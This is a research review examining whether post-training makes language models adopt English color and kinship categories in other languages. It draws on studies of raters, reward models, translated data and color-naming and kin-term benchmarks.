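Sahu and colleagues then tried two fixes on Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters. First, they trained it further on only the cultural items, which barely helped. Accuracy rose 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, but fell 0.8 on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and 5 on mathematics. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls these "smaller improvements", although only the NormAd score improved. For the second fix, they started from the base model and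 kept all the data, but labelled the examples by culture, place and task. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose 8 points on NormAd and 6 on a test of social bias, but fell 1 on BLEnD.

The labels added no new cultural text, so at least some of the missing ability must have been the ability to use what the model had already learned. That is slightly at odds with the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Sahu and colleagues also say they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining a model later forgets or overwrites. Their main result describes datasets, so it makes a loss of categories during post-training plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

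### Raters and the answers they see

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe current preference datasets as almost exclusively English, as the data for InstructGPT was. Raters who read only English never choose between *goluboj* and *sinij*, the Russian words for light and dark blue. Their preferences could affect a model's Russian only if training on English answers also changed its Russian ones. Dierking and colleagues found that a preference trained on some topics carried over to held-out questions about work and family, but this doesn't show that preferences carry over from one language to another.

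Some developers do recruit raters by language. In the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 7.1% of annotators for the multilingual part were in South Korea and 12.9% in China. For the general part, 10.8% were in Canada and less than 0.05% in South Korea. Amplification should help where native speakers judge their own language. If nearly all Korean raters reject an answer in which a woman calls her older brother *hyŏng*, tuning will make the model almost certain to use *oppa* instead. The native speakers who do this work may still be unusual among speakers of their language. *CARE* (2025) recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to judge cultural answers, but most were international college students, and five of the Japanese annotators had lived abroad.

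Even representative raters can choose only among the answers they see, so they can't show a preference for a kind of answer that is missing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 finished models. All the models favored secular and self-expressive values when answering in English, and this range matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that leaned toward tradition, or none that leaned toward economic and physical security.

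The same could happen with categories. If all four Korean candidates use the same kin term, the ratings contain no information about the alternatives. The proposed fix is to ask one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. On average, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and it taught models varied preferences better than ordinary samples from 21 models did. For kin terms, the request would have to name the distinction, since four answers with different values could all use *hyŏngje*.

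### Reward models outside English

A reward model may understand some languages poorly. *mR3* (2025) reported that reward models still did worse outside English and that few were multilingual. Newer ones have improved. *CroCo* (2026) found that two recent judges beat earlier baselines at picking the better of two answers across 23 languages.

But that test consists of translated English material, so skill on it may be a poor measure of cultural awareness. For *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test covering ten cultures, in which a reward model has to pick the one suitable answer from four. They then tuned the same instruction-tuned model separately with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on the cultural test accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the tuned models' performance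 on cultural tasks, while scores on a translated test accounted for less than 10%. Because every run started from the same model, this is good evidence that the choice of reward model changes how post-training affects cultural performance.

The best judge in the test, a large Qwen model, averaged 76.5%, where guessing would give 25%. It scored higher in Korean (76.4%) than in English (71.5%). A conventional reward model built on Llama showed the expected pattern, scoring higher in English (77.5%) than in Arabic (66.9%) or Vietnamese (64.3%). Most of the judges relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on cultural substance. Such a judge might reward an answer for containing *oppa* without checking that the speaker is a woman.

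A bias for or against a whole language would matter only where training compares answers in different languages. When both answers are in the same language, the bias adds the same amount to r_A and r_B, so the gap between them doesn't change. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) looked for a bias of this kind, in favour of lower-resource languages, by giving eight judges parallel material in up to 23 languages.

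### Translated and synthetic examples

Translation is a more direct way for English categories to enter a model. To build their multilingual training set, Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, which produced about three million items. The original prompts made only the distinctions English makes. A translator therefore has to guess whether a brother is older or younger for Hungarian, or choose between Russian words for blue, and can guess wrong, as Google Translate did in Javanese. In instruction tuning, the model would learn the guess as the correct answer.

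Synthetic answers could have the same effect if the model that writes them already has English habits. Dolci is partly synthetic, and a model supplies the judgments in UltraFeedback. The case for this cause is strong in principle but indirect, because none of these studies trained one model on translated answers and another on native ones, then compared their kin terms or color categories.

### A preference for familiar text

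In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that human annotators systematically favor familiar text. The researchers call this typicality bias and consider it a main reason why post-training makes models' answers less varied. In the formula, the bias adds an amount to the reward that increases with an answer's starting probability, π_base. Suppose that amount is 0.1 × ln(π_base) and the model initially uses one of two wordings 60% of the time. Even if raters find the wordings otherwise equally good, tuning raises that share to 69% at β = 10 and 84% at β = 30.

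AI judges also seem to prefer text that they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. This makes it less likely that preferences narrow with each generation when tuned models judge the next.

A bias toward familiar wording should mostly strengthen each language's most common words. The most familiar wording in Korean, for example, normally reflects Korean distinctions. The bias would favour English distinctions only if the model's Korean already followed them before post-training.

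### What each cause predicts

These causes can act together, but each would leave a different pattern. The predictions below are inferences from how each cause works. For space, some languages locate objects by compass directions, while English mostly uses *left* and *right*. For emotion, another language's nearest equivalent of an English word such as *anger* may cover a different range of feelings.

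| Cause | Color | Kinship | Space | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English-speaking raters | Little change, since few raters care about the boundaries | Little change, unless preferences spread from English | More *left* and *right*, because compass directions sound odd to raters | A shift toward English concepts, because raters often judge how answers handle feelings |
| Reward models weak outside English | More errors, with no steady direction | More culture-specific terms, sometimes for the wrong speaker | More errors, mainly in languages with little text | More culture-specific words, used loosely |
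| Little cultural content in the data | Possible forgetting of rarer terms | Possible forgetting, less so in tasks such as writing messages | Possible forgetting, worst for rarely described regions | Facts about emotions survive better than norms for expressing them |
| Translated or synthetic answers | English boundaries, such as a single Russian blue | Lost or wrongly guessed age and sex | *Left* and *right* replace compass directions | The nearest word takes on the English range |
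| Preference for familiar text | Common terms replace rarer ones | The commonest kin term spreads | The commonest system in that language's texts spreads | Broad words replace precise ones |

Testing models in a language with one word for both green and blue would help separate the last two causes. Translated answers should push the model to split that category, while a preference for familiar text should push it to keep using the single word, because that word is the common one.

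## Does post-training make color naming more English?

When the question is in English, instruction-tuned models tend to match English speakers' color naming more closely than base models do. No published study seems to have made the same comparison in several languages. The evidence on other languages comes from tests of either a post-trained model or a base model, but not both versions of the same model.

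### How languages divide color

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared how speakers of 20 languages, all living in the San Francisco Bay Area, named a set of color chips. They proposed that languages build their basic color vocabulary from eleven categories, which in English are red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, brown, pink, black, white and grey (*Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages*, 2019). They also proposed that languages gain these terms in a fairly fixed order. A language with two terms separates light colors from dark ones, the third term is for red, and words for green and yellow come before a word for blue.

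Most of these speakers were bilingual, so English may have influenced their answers. The World Color Survey largely avoided this problem. Between 1976 and 1980, Berlin, Kay and their colleagues gathered color names in 110 unwritten languages, mostly from small, non-industrial societies. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) reports an average of 24 speakers per language. Each speaker named the colors of 330 chips, 320 from the 8-by-40 color chart and 10 ranging from black through gray to white.

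The color-naming systems differed considerably, but languages with the same number of terms tended to have boundaries in similar places. The survey covered only unwritten languages, so it has no data on English, Russian or Korean. For English, researchers often use a 2014 study in which Lindsey and Brown asked Americans to name the same chips.

### Why color systems vary only within limits

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) explains this pattern as a compromise. A larger vocabulary takes more effort to use but tells the listener more precisely what the speaker means. The paper models this compromise with the Information Bottleneck, a general method for compressing information about one thing while keeping as much as possible of what it reveals about another. Researchers have also applied the method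 to grammatical person, words like *this* and *that*, and tense (*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, 2026).

A small example shows the two quantities involved. Suppose speakers of a language have to name four colors that form a ring: red, yellow, green and blue. All four come up equally often. Speakers have a blurred mental picture of each color, so someone thinking of red gives a probability of ½ to red and ¼ to each of its neighbors, yellow and blue.

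| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for red and yellow, one for green and blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| One word for red and green, one for yellow and blue | 1 | 0 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.50 |

Complexity is the mutual information I(M;W) between the speaker's mental pictures, M, and the words, W. If every color has one fixed name, this equals the entropy of the words, so a language with two equally common words has a complexity of 1 bit. Accuracy is I(W;U), the information that a word gives the listener about the color itself, U. The two languages with two words are equally complex. But a word for red and yellow makes those two colors more likely than the others, while a word for red and green leaves all four equally likely. Languages that group similar colors are therefore more accurate at the same complexity.

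An efficient language has the lowest possible value of:

F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

Here β is the weight on accuracy and is unrelated to the β in the RLHF formula. When β is 1 or less, one word for everything is best. As β increases, the best vocabulary splits in sudden steps into more categories, until each color has its own word.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this to the 330 chips. They modeled each mental picture as a bell curve around a chip in CIELAB, a color space in which colors the same distance apart look roughly equally different. They also estimated how often people need to talk about each color. For each language, they then found the β at which it came closest to the theoretical optimum. All 110 languages in the survey, plus American English, were near that optimum.

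The researchers estimated the need for each color from the naming data itself, which might have made the fit look better than it was, so they repeated the test on languages they had left out of the estimate. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier account that measured complexity by the number of common color terms. The artificial languages on the optimal curve also resembled the real ones. The average distance between them was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the earlier account.

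English therefore isn't uniquely efficient, because a language with four terms can lie just as close to the limit, at a lower β. A move toward English can raise or lower complexity, depending on the starting language. In the earlier eight-chip example, merging the two Russian blues lowers complexity from 1.5 bits to 1. Vietnamese *xanh* covers both green and blue, so a model that split it as English does would make its color naming more complex.

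### Thirty-nine models name colors in English

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 models from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2. Of these, 18 were base models and 21 were instruction-tuned, including 15 pairs of base and tuned versions of the same model. The tuned versions had generally been preference-tuned too, so the comparison measures the combined effect of several stages of post-training.

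Each model received the red, green and blue values of one chip at a time, without seeing its earlier answers. The prompt listed 14 allowed words: the 11 basic English color terms plus *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*. The multimodal models also took a version of the test that showed a colored square. Imel and Zaslavsky used normalized information distance to compare each model's partition with that of Lindsey and Brown's American speakers.

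Larger models and instruction-tuned models tended to have color-naming systems that were more complex and closer to English. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B came close to dividing colors the way the American speakers did, though no model matched them perfectly. Many of the other models had simpler systems than English.

Imel and Zaslavsky cite Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as evidence that neither size nor tuning guarantees an English-like color-naming system. But they also chose it for their second experiment as one of the large models that had done well on this task, so it was probably an intermediate case.

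Two other models produced coherent color-naming systems that did not resemble English even after post-training. Olmo 2 32B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B Instruct (when shown images) instead resembled Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey. They are unlikely to have learned this from Mayoruna texts, which are very scarce. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that these models may have a general tendency toward human-like color categories. A simpler possible explanation is that any model that uses only a few of the 14 words, and groups similar colors under each, will probably resemble some language with a small color vocabulary.

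Imel and Zaslavsky also followed Olmo 2 32B through its training, but all the checkpoints came from the base model, before any post-training. During the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens, the model's color naming became only slightly closer to English, toward the end. It then became much closer within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage. They graph these changes but don't list the scores.

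The paper's main text calls this second stage instruction tuning, but its appendix describes it as further training of the base model on 843 billion curated tokens, including high-quality web text, academic writing and instruction data. The jump could have come from any part of that mixture. The checkpoints don't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning, because both came later. They show that a large move toward English naming can happen before post-training officially begins.

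The checkpoint test also used a different prompt, which labeled the numbers as "rgb". Imel and Zaslavsky added this hint because it could improve performance. The Olmo assistant that resembled Mayoruna was tested without it, so its result isn't directly comparable with the checkpoints' results.

### Closer to English, or better at the test?

The main result could mean that post-training gives models English color categories. Instruction data is mostly in English, and the gap between base and tuned models appeared across model families. If post-training changed how a model groups colors in general, its answers in Russian or Vietnamese might also move toward English categories.

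The other reading is that tuned models are simply better at the task. The question and the allowed words were in English, so the American speakers' color names were effectively the right answers, and improvement at the task can look like a move toward English.

Several findings support this second reading. Many of the base models had no coherent color categories for tuning to replace. Tuning was also associated with higher complexity, which suggests that models gained distinctions. And if a hint as small as "rgb" can improve the answers, some of the base models' failures must have come from misunderstanding the question.

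The prompt probably put base models at a disadvantage too, because it had instructions but no worked examples. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), base models that saw one example could list answers in roughly the right proportions. Without that example, this ability might have looked like a product of tuning. Imel and Zaslavsky scored the probabilities of the allowed words, but that doesn't help a model that misunderstands what the three numbers mean.

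The second reading is better supported, though the first could still be true. Tuning might teach a model to name colors well in English and also impose English color boundaries on other languages, which an experiment in English cannot detect.

### Color systems with invented words

Imel and Zaslavsky's second experiment removed the English labels and used iterated learning, in which each learner is taught the previous learner's answers. In theory, if all the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior expectations, the languages the chain eventually produces reflect those expectations. In a 2013 experiment, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths had people learn invented color words this way. Over 13 generations, naming systems that started out random came to resemble those in the World Color Survey.

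The language model version worked as follows.

1. The model saw examples that paired three numbers with a nonsense word such as *tovo* or *feglu*. The pairings were random at first. There were six examples for each allowed word, so a six-word language had 36. The prompt called the numbers "features" and never mentioned color.
2. The model then labeled all 330 chips, with its ten most recent answers in view.
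3. A random sample of those labels became the examples for the next generation.
4. The chain continued for up to 13 generations, or until every chip had the same name twice in a row.

The systems became more efficient and more like human languages, and usually came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency after about four generations. Gemini 2.0's systems covered the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B also produced efficient systems, but only simpler ones.

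Memory for examples may account for some of this difference. With 14 words, a model had to use 84 examples, and most of the models immediately settled on simple systems. Imel and Zaslavsky compared the models with a basic program that gave each chip the label of the numerically closest example. With 14 words, Gemini's systems were more like human languages than the program's were, while those of the leading open-weight models were less so. Four smaller models did worse still, and 19 of their 20 chains ended with the same word for all colors.

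Gemini's results are evidence that a tuned model can do more than reproduce English color words. Its four-word system was closest to Mayoruna, for example, and its six-word system to Paya, a language of Honduras. But the 110 languages compared did not include English, so English could not have been the closest match even for the 14-word system. The invented words also don't rule out indirect influence from English, because a model could recognize the numbers as colors and rely on what it had read about them.

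The four main models and the four smaller ones in this experiment were all instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether post-training created these tendencies, weakened them or left them unchanged. Running the same chains with base models would be informative, because base models can learn from examples and no one would need to translate the labels.

### How similar are people's color names across languages?

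An assistant's Dutch or Italian color names may resemble English ones simply because Dutch or Italian speakers' names do. Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) measured this with 2,280 people across 22 languages in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*. Participants had grown up speaking only the language they were tested in, and each named 50 of the 330 chips, using a single everyday word for each chip.

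The researchers used the adjusted Rand index, which scores identical partitions as 1, to compare the most common names. Italian scored 0.59 against English and Russian scored 0.55. Dutch scored 0.70, the same as two online samples of English speakers compared with each other. A model that used the English partition in Dutch would therefore do almost no harm, and a test in Dutch could hardly detect it.

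Japanese had the lowest score the researchers highlight, 0.42, but that figure is hard to interpret because two halves of the Japanese speaker sample agreed with each other at only 0.43. Agreement between halves of the Korean sample was similar, at 0.42. Tests in these languages would need more speakers before a model's distance from those speakers meant much.

The online samples were also more alike than the languages of the World Color Survey, with an average agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.43. They used more color terms, averaging about 8.5 compared with 5.7 in a count that gives little weight to rare words. Niedermann and colleagues think industrialization and contact between cultures may have increased the number of terms. A shift toward English would be easier to detect in languages unlike English, but models are often least proficient in those languages.

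### Assistants in other languages

The first tests of assistants in several languages used GPT-4 and older models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Marjieh and colleagues compared three generations of GPT models with English and Russian speakers, again using the adjusted Rand index.

| Model | Agreement with English speakers | Agreement with Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
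| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Agreement with speakers rose by almost the same amount in English and Russian. If newer models had been imposing English boundaries on Russian, agreement with Russian speakers should have fallen further behind agreement with English speakers. But the three models differ in pretraining, and Imel and Zaslavsky describe all of them as instruction-tuned, so the table cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

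GPT-4 distinguished the two Russian blues, but drew the line in a slightly different place from Russian speakers. Its most common name was *sinij* (dark blue) for 18 chips and *goluboj* (light blue) for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It also separated *fioletovyj* (violet) from *lilovyj* (lilac), as Russian speakers did. However, it had to choose from a list that included all four words, so this is weaker evidence about the words it would use by default.

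Niedermann and colleagues gave GPT-4 each color chip as a hex code and asked it to name the color in its own words, 50 times in each of their 22 languages. GPT-4 had a different color map for each language. It tended to use more terms in languages where people did, although the correlation was modest (0.39), and it almost always used more terms than people did.

The Vietnamese results come closest to separating a shift toward English from a shrinking vocabulary. Vietnamese speakers used *xanh*, which covers both green and blue, for 148 of the 330 chips, and GPT-4 used it for 140. GPT-4 called only five chips *lục*, a narrower word for green, so it had largely kept the Vietnamese category. But the instructions made this more likely. Vietnamese speakers often specify which color they mean by adding a word to *xanh*, as in *xanh lá cây* ("leaf green"), and the prompt asked for a single word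 and ruled out compounds. A test that allowed compounds would be more convincing.

The extra terms in other languages did not come from ordinary English usage either. In German, GPT-4's most common category was *türkis* (turquoise), which covered 55 chips but didn't appear on the German speakers' map. GPT-4 called 21 chips *gold* and had no category for *gelb* (yellow), which covered 14 chips on the speakers' map. It also overused *turquoise* in Marjieh and colleagues' English test, choosing it for 46 chips, compared with 15 for English speakers.

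GPT-4's Korean color names may show the influence of English vocabulary. For 49 chips, its most common name was a loanword for mint, beige, lilac, chocolate or wine. Of these words, only the one for mint appeared on the Korean speakers' map, where it covered six chips. GPT-4's English answers also included *mint*, *beige*, *lilac* and *burgundy*, while the online English speakers' map had only basic terms such as *green* and *purple*. GPT-4's Korean answers may therefore reflect how it names colors in English rather than how English speakers do. The researchers' system prompt was in English for every language, which might have encouraged this.

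Niedermann and colleagues attribute GPT-4's rarer words to its training on written text and its poor sense of what people would say in everyday conversation. Hex codes may also have contributed, since they mostly appear in writing about design. But GPT-4V, the version given images, also used more terms than people did. That comparison is rougher, because GPT-4V gave only one answer per chip and the researchers did not merge its rare words into common ones as they did for the others. Post-training could have encouraged more specific names, but the study included no base model to test this.

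In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested six more recent open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed the models 957 colors, collected 100 answers for each, and repeated the test in English and nine other languages. All the models shared 22 color terms in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and 6 or 7 in each of Italian, French and Portuguese.

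The researchers plausibly attribute these gaps to training data that favors English and Chinese. However, the count measures agreement among the models, not the size of any model's vocabulary. As the researchers point out, one model that is weak in Italian can shrink the whole Italian list. A short list also doesn't imply that a model divides colors the way English does, since it might know few Italian color words and still use *azzurro* (light blue) as Italians do.

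Even in English, the models named colors differently. GLM-4.1V used the shared terms for more than 88% of its answers and called many different shades simply *blue*. About half of Qwen 2.5's answers fell outside the shared list, often because it added a modifier, as in *light blue*. In a separate test, when the researchers varied the size of the language model in the InternVL family but kept the visual part the same, the choice of color words changed, so at least some of these habits come from the language model. The main test used only finished models, so we can't tell from this study how much post-training contributes to them.

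### Color before post-training

*Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) shows that two languages can influence each other's color terms in a model without any post-training. It compared small neural networks trained to describe colors in English, in Chinese or in both. The English-only model often used *teal*, but the bilingual model, like the Chinese-only one, had no common word for that color. The Chinese-only model also had no common word for orange, while the bilingual model used *chéngsè*. Each language still kept its main color contrasts. Modern language models are far larger and train on much more text, but they could mix languages in a similar way during pretraining.

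In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six pretrained models written color descriptions, such as "dark green", in up to ten languages and recorded the activity in each layer. For each language, they calculated how similar each model's representations of different colors were to one another. They then compared these patterns of similarity between languages, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern.

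Agreement between the languages' patterns was highest at the input, at 0.56 to 0.71 depending on the model, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B kept the most agreement, and Qwen 2.5 7B the least. These pretrained models apparently did not convert every language's colors into one English-like arrangement before producing a word.

But the differences in the late layers may not match real differences between languages. Loyola and colleagues compared the languages with one another, not with native speakers' categories. Differences in grammar, or in how a model splits words into tokens, could also reduce agreement between languages. The late layers compressed information in general, and their match with human color perception also fell, by about 80% from its early peak on ordinary English descriptions. A model could have very different representations in Russian and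 English at its last layer without having a clear boundary between *sinij* and *goluboj*.

The input also matters, because the words "light blue" already give the model a category, while a hex code requires it to choose one. Researchers could still use the same method to compare these models with their tuned versions, which Loyola and colleagues did not do. If post-training pushes other languages toward English, their patterns in the late layers should be more like the English one in the tuned versions.

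### The missing comparison

Much of the material for a multilingual test already exists. Researchers could put Niedermann and colleagues' questions to Imel and Zaslavsky's 15 pairs of models in Russian, Italian and Vietnamese, and compare the results with the speakers' maps. *Colour in Translation* (2026) adds 6,408 unique human color-naming responses from experiments in British and American English, French, Greek and Himba. Greek is useful because, like Russian, it has separate basic terms for light and dark blue. Himba, spoken in Namibia, has far fewer basic color terms than English, but current models may not be proficient enough in it for the test.

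Olmo would be best for separating the stages, because its developers have also released versions from after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. But Olmo 2 was trained mainly on English text, so its base model may have no stable Russian or Vietnamese color categories to lose. A more multilingual family such as Qwen or Gemma would be better for studying other languages, even if it let us compare only the base model and the finished assistant.

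Dictionaries would be a risky source for the lists of allowed words. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* uses dictionaries for 2,491 languages and dialects, but it finds the words by translating English color terms. A list made this way could build in the English distinctions that the test is meant to detect.

GPT-4's frequent use of "turquoise" suggests comparing a model's Russian answers with its own English answers, as well as with those of Russian and English speakers. If tuning moved the Russian answers closer to the model's English answers but no closer to those of English speakers, the model would be transferring its own color-naming patterns from one language to another. Comparing its answers only with those of human speakers would miss this.

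## Do tuned models keep kinship distinctions that English lacks?

Tuned models often fail to write the correct kin term when it draws a distinction English lacks, even when the prompt spells out the relationship. But their wrong answers usually contain another kin term from the same language, not an English one. Researchers have tested only tuned models, so we don't yet know whether post-training causes these failures.

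### What kin terms encode

A kin term can encode a relative's sex and generation, who is older, the side of the family, whether the tie is by blood or marriage, and the speaker's sex. Hallam, Kirby and colleagues (2025) point out that English speakers distinguish siblings by sex, Indonesian speakers by age (*kakak* for an older sibling, *adik* for a younger one), and Hindi speakers by both.

Most of the words below come from Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*.

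| Relative | English | Hindi | Tamil | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder brother | brother | bhaiya | anna | hyŏng (man speaking), oppa (woman speaking) |
| Elder sister | sister | didi | akka | nuna (man speaking), ŏnni (woman speaking) |
| Father's elder brother | uncle | tau | periyappa | keun-abeoji |
| Father's younger brother | uncle | chacha | chithappa | samchon |
| Mother's brother | uncle | mama | mama | oe-samchon |
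| Father's mother | grandmother | dadi | paati | halmeoni |
| Mother's mother | grandmother | nani | paati | oe-halmeoni |

English doesn't always make the fewest distinctions. Tamil has one word for both grandmothers, as English does, and the Dutch word *neef* covers both a nephew and a male cousin. In Lau Fijian, a brother and sister call each other *weka*, which means a sibling of the opposite sex. The Dutch and Fijian examples come from *Kinbank* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2023), which describes a database of 210,903 kin terms from 1,229 languages.

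### Why kin systems vary only within limits

In 2012 Charles Kemp and Terry Regier explained the variety of kinship systems as a compromise between simplicity and informativeness. In *Kinship and Human Thought*, a commentary on their study, Levinson (2012) notes that there are about 10⁵⁵ ways to group the 56 relatives they considered, but the 487 real systems in their sample cluster in a small part of that range.

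Kemp and Regier measured the complexity of kinship terms by counting the rules needed to define every term from a few basic ideas, such as "parent" and "female". For example, a mother is a female parent, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent. English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States in which men and women use different words for their grandchildren, needs 24. Its terms are more complex, but they leave the listener less doubt about who the speaker means.

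Levinson objects that many of the kinship systems may resemble one another because they descend from the same early ones, not because the same compromise developed separately in each language. Social organization matters too, since some types of kinship system tend to occur in societies that trace clans through the mother, and others in societies that trace them through the father.

Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people need to mention each relative, and assumed that these frequencies were the same for every language. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*. They counted phrases such as "my mother" separately in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese texts. They also measured complexity by mutual information, as in the Information Bottleneck approach to color, instead of by counting rules.

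Suppose people mention elder brothers, younger brothers, elder sisters and younger sisters equally often. Hindi, with four words, has a complexity of 2 bits and leaves the listener no uncertainty about which sibling is meant. English, with two words, has a complexity of 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Complexity and uncertainty always add up to 2 bits, the entropy of the distribution over the four siblings.

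Le and colleagues prove that this sum is the lowest possible whenever the listener interprets the words ideally. All four languages therefore reach this minimum, but so would a language with one word for elder brothers and younger sisters and another for everyone else. The method can measure how much a listener's mistakes raise the sum, but it can't show that real kin systems are better than strange ones. The evidence for that still comes from the rule count, which is higher for groupings that are hard to define.

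### Recording the missing words

*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) defines a lexical gap as a meaning that a language can express only by freely combining words. Northern Sami has separate words for a father's elder brother (*eahki*), a father's younger brother (*čeahci*) and a mother's brother (*eanu*). English needs a phrase for each of the first two.

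Their dataset covers 198 kinship meanings and lists 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. Most of the gaps come from an anthropological survey published in 1970. The researchers inferred others from Wiktionary, reasoning that a language has a gap if it has no word for a meaning or for the next broader one. Speakers of eight languages checked the results and found that 99.7% of the inferred gaps were correct, though the method had missed about 15% of the gaps that exist.

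The boundary between a fixed expression and a free combination is less certain. Khishigsuren and colleagues accept "elder brother" as a fixed English expression, so they count no gap in English there. Khalilia and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same people, do mark a gap. A benchmark that takes its correct answers from such a dataset inherits these decisions.

Kinbank places each kinship term on a grid of 115 positions in the family, such as "a man's younger brother", rather than comparing it to English words. A kinship test could use these positions the way a color test uses color chips. But Kinbank mostly records terms of reference, the words people use to say who a relative is to them. People often use different words to address the same relative, which affects how we should interpret the main test of language models.

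### Birthday greetings in three languages

Pardasani and Singh tested five open-weight models on 25 relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Each English prompt asked for a short message in one of the three languages, wishing a relative a happy birthday or inviting them to the user's wedding. Some prompts used a general word such as *uncle*. Others specified the relationship fully, as in "father's elder brother", and added the speaker's sex or position in the family where the correct word depended on it.

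The researchers ran each prompt three times and collected 4,500 messages. A program marked a message correct if it contained an accepted kin term in the right script. The table shows the results for the fully specified prompts, with the figures for each language calculated from the researchers' counts of failures.

| Model | Hindi | Tamil | Korean | All three | Choosing from four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
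| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 67% | 77% | 72% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55% | 43% | 49% | 49% | not tested |
| Sarvam-M | 45% | 47% | 30% | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 31% | 42% | 35% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 35% | 0% | 24% | 78% |

The last column reports a test in which two of the models had to choose the right term from four options. GPT-OSS-120B gave a usable answer for 75 of the 77 combinations of relationship, language and speaker. It chose correctly for 90.67% of those 75, but wrote an accepted term in only 36.00% of its messages for the same combinations. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 77.92% and 24.24%.

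Pardasani and Singh describe the gap as a difference between two formats, multiple-choice questions and written messages. They don't treat it as proof that the models know the words but don't use them. The multiple-choice options gave the models the spelling and the script, and the wrong options were often easy to rule out. One Hindi question asked for a father's younger brother and offered *chacha*, *tau*, *bhatija* (a brother's son) and *mausi* (a mother's sister). Of the wrong options, only *tau* also meant an uncle. The models also chose each answer once, with no randomness, but wrote their messages with some.

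Llama's gap also depends heavily on Korean. It chose the right Korean word all 27 times, but none of its 162 Korean messages contained any Korean letters. It wrote Korean in the Latin alphabet, mixed with English, and 120 of the messages included an English translation. With Korean excluded, Llama chose correctly 66% of the time and wrote an accepted term 37% of the time, so the gap falls from 54 points to 29. GPT-OSS-120B did not have this problem with scripts, and its gap was at least 42 points in every language.

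The scoring could make the models look worse or better than they are. Some of the expected words are unlikely in a real message. Hindi *sala* means a wife's brother but is also a common insult, and someone writing to a niece would normally use her name. This may partly explain the low scores for relatives by marriage, such as 20% for a wife's brother and 7% for a younger sister's husband. It can't be the only reason, because Hindi speakers do address an elder sister's husband as *jijaji*, and that relationship scored only 16% across the three languages.

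The program could also pass wrong answers, because it looked for the accepted term anywhere in the message, even inside a longer word. Korean *oe-halmeoni* (mother's mother) contains *halmeoni* (father's mother), so a message that used the maternal word for a paternal grandmother would still pass. Nobody has checked a sample of the messages by hand, so we don't know how common these errors are.

### Do the errors drift toward English?

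The five models failed on 1,290 of their fully specified messages. Of these, 52% contained a different kin term from the researchers' list for the same language, 27% were in the right script but contained no listed term, and 20% had no letters in the right script. The breakdown doesn't measure how often the models used English-style general terms. A Hindi message that used the English loanword *uncle* in Hindi script would be in the second group, along with messages that used a name or a regional word.

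GPT-OSS-120B mistakenly called a maternal grandmother *dadiji*, a respectful form of the word for a father's mother, and a sister's daughter *bhatiji*, which means a brother's daughter. These are Hindi words, but a model that uses *dadi* for both grandmothers groups them as English does. A measure that compares partitions, such as normalized information distance, would record this as a move toward English even though no English word appears.

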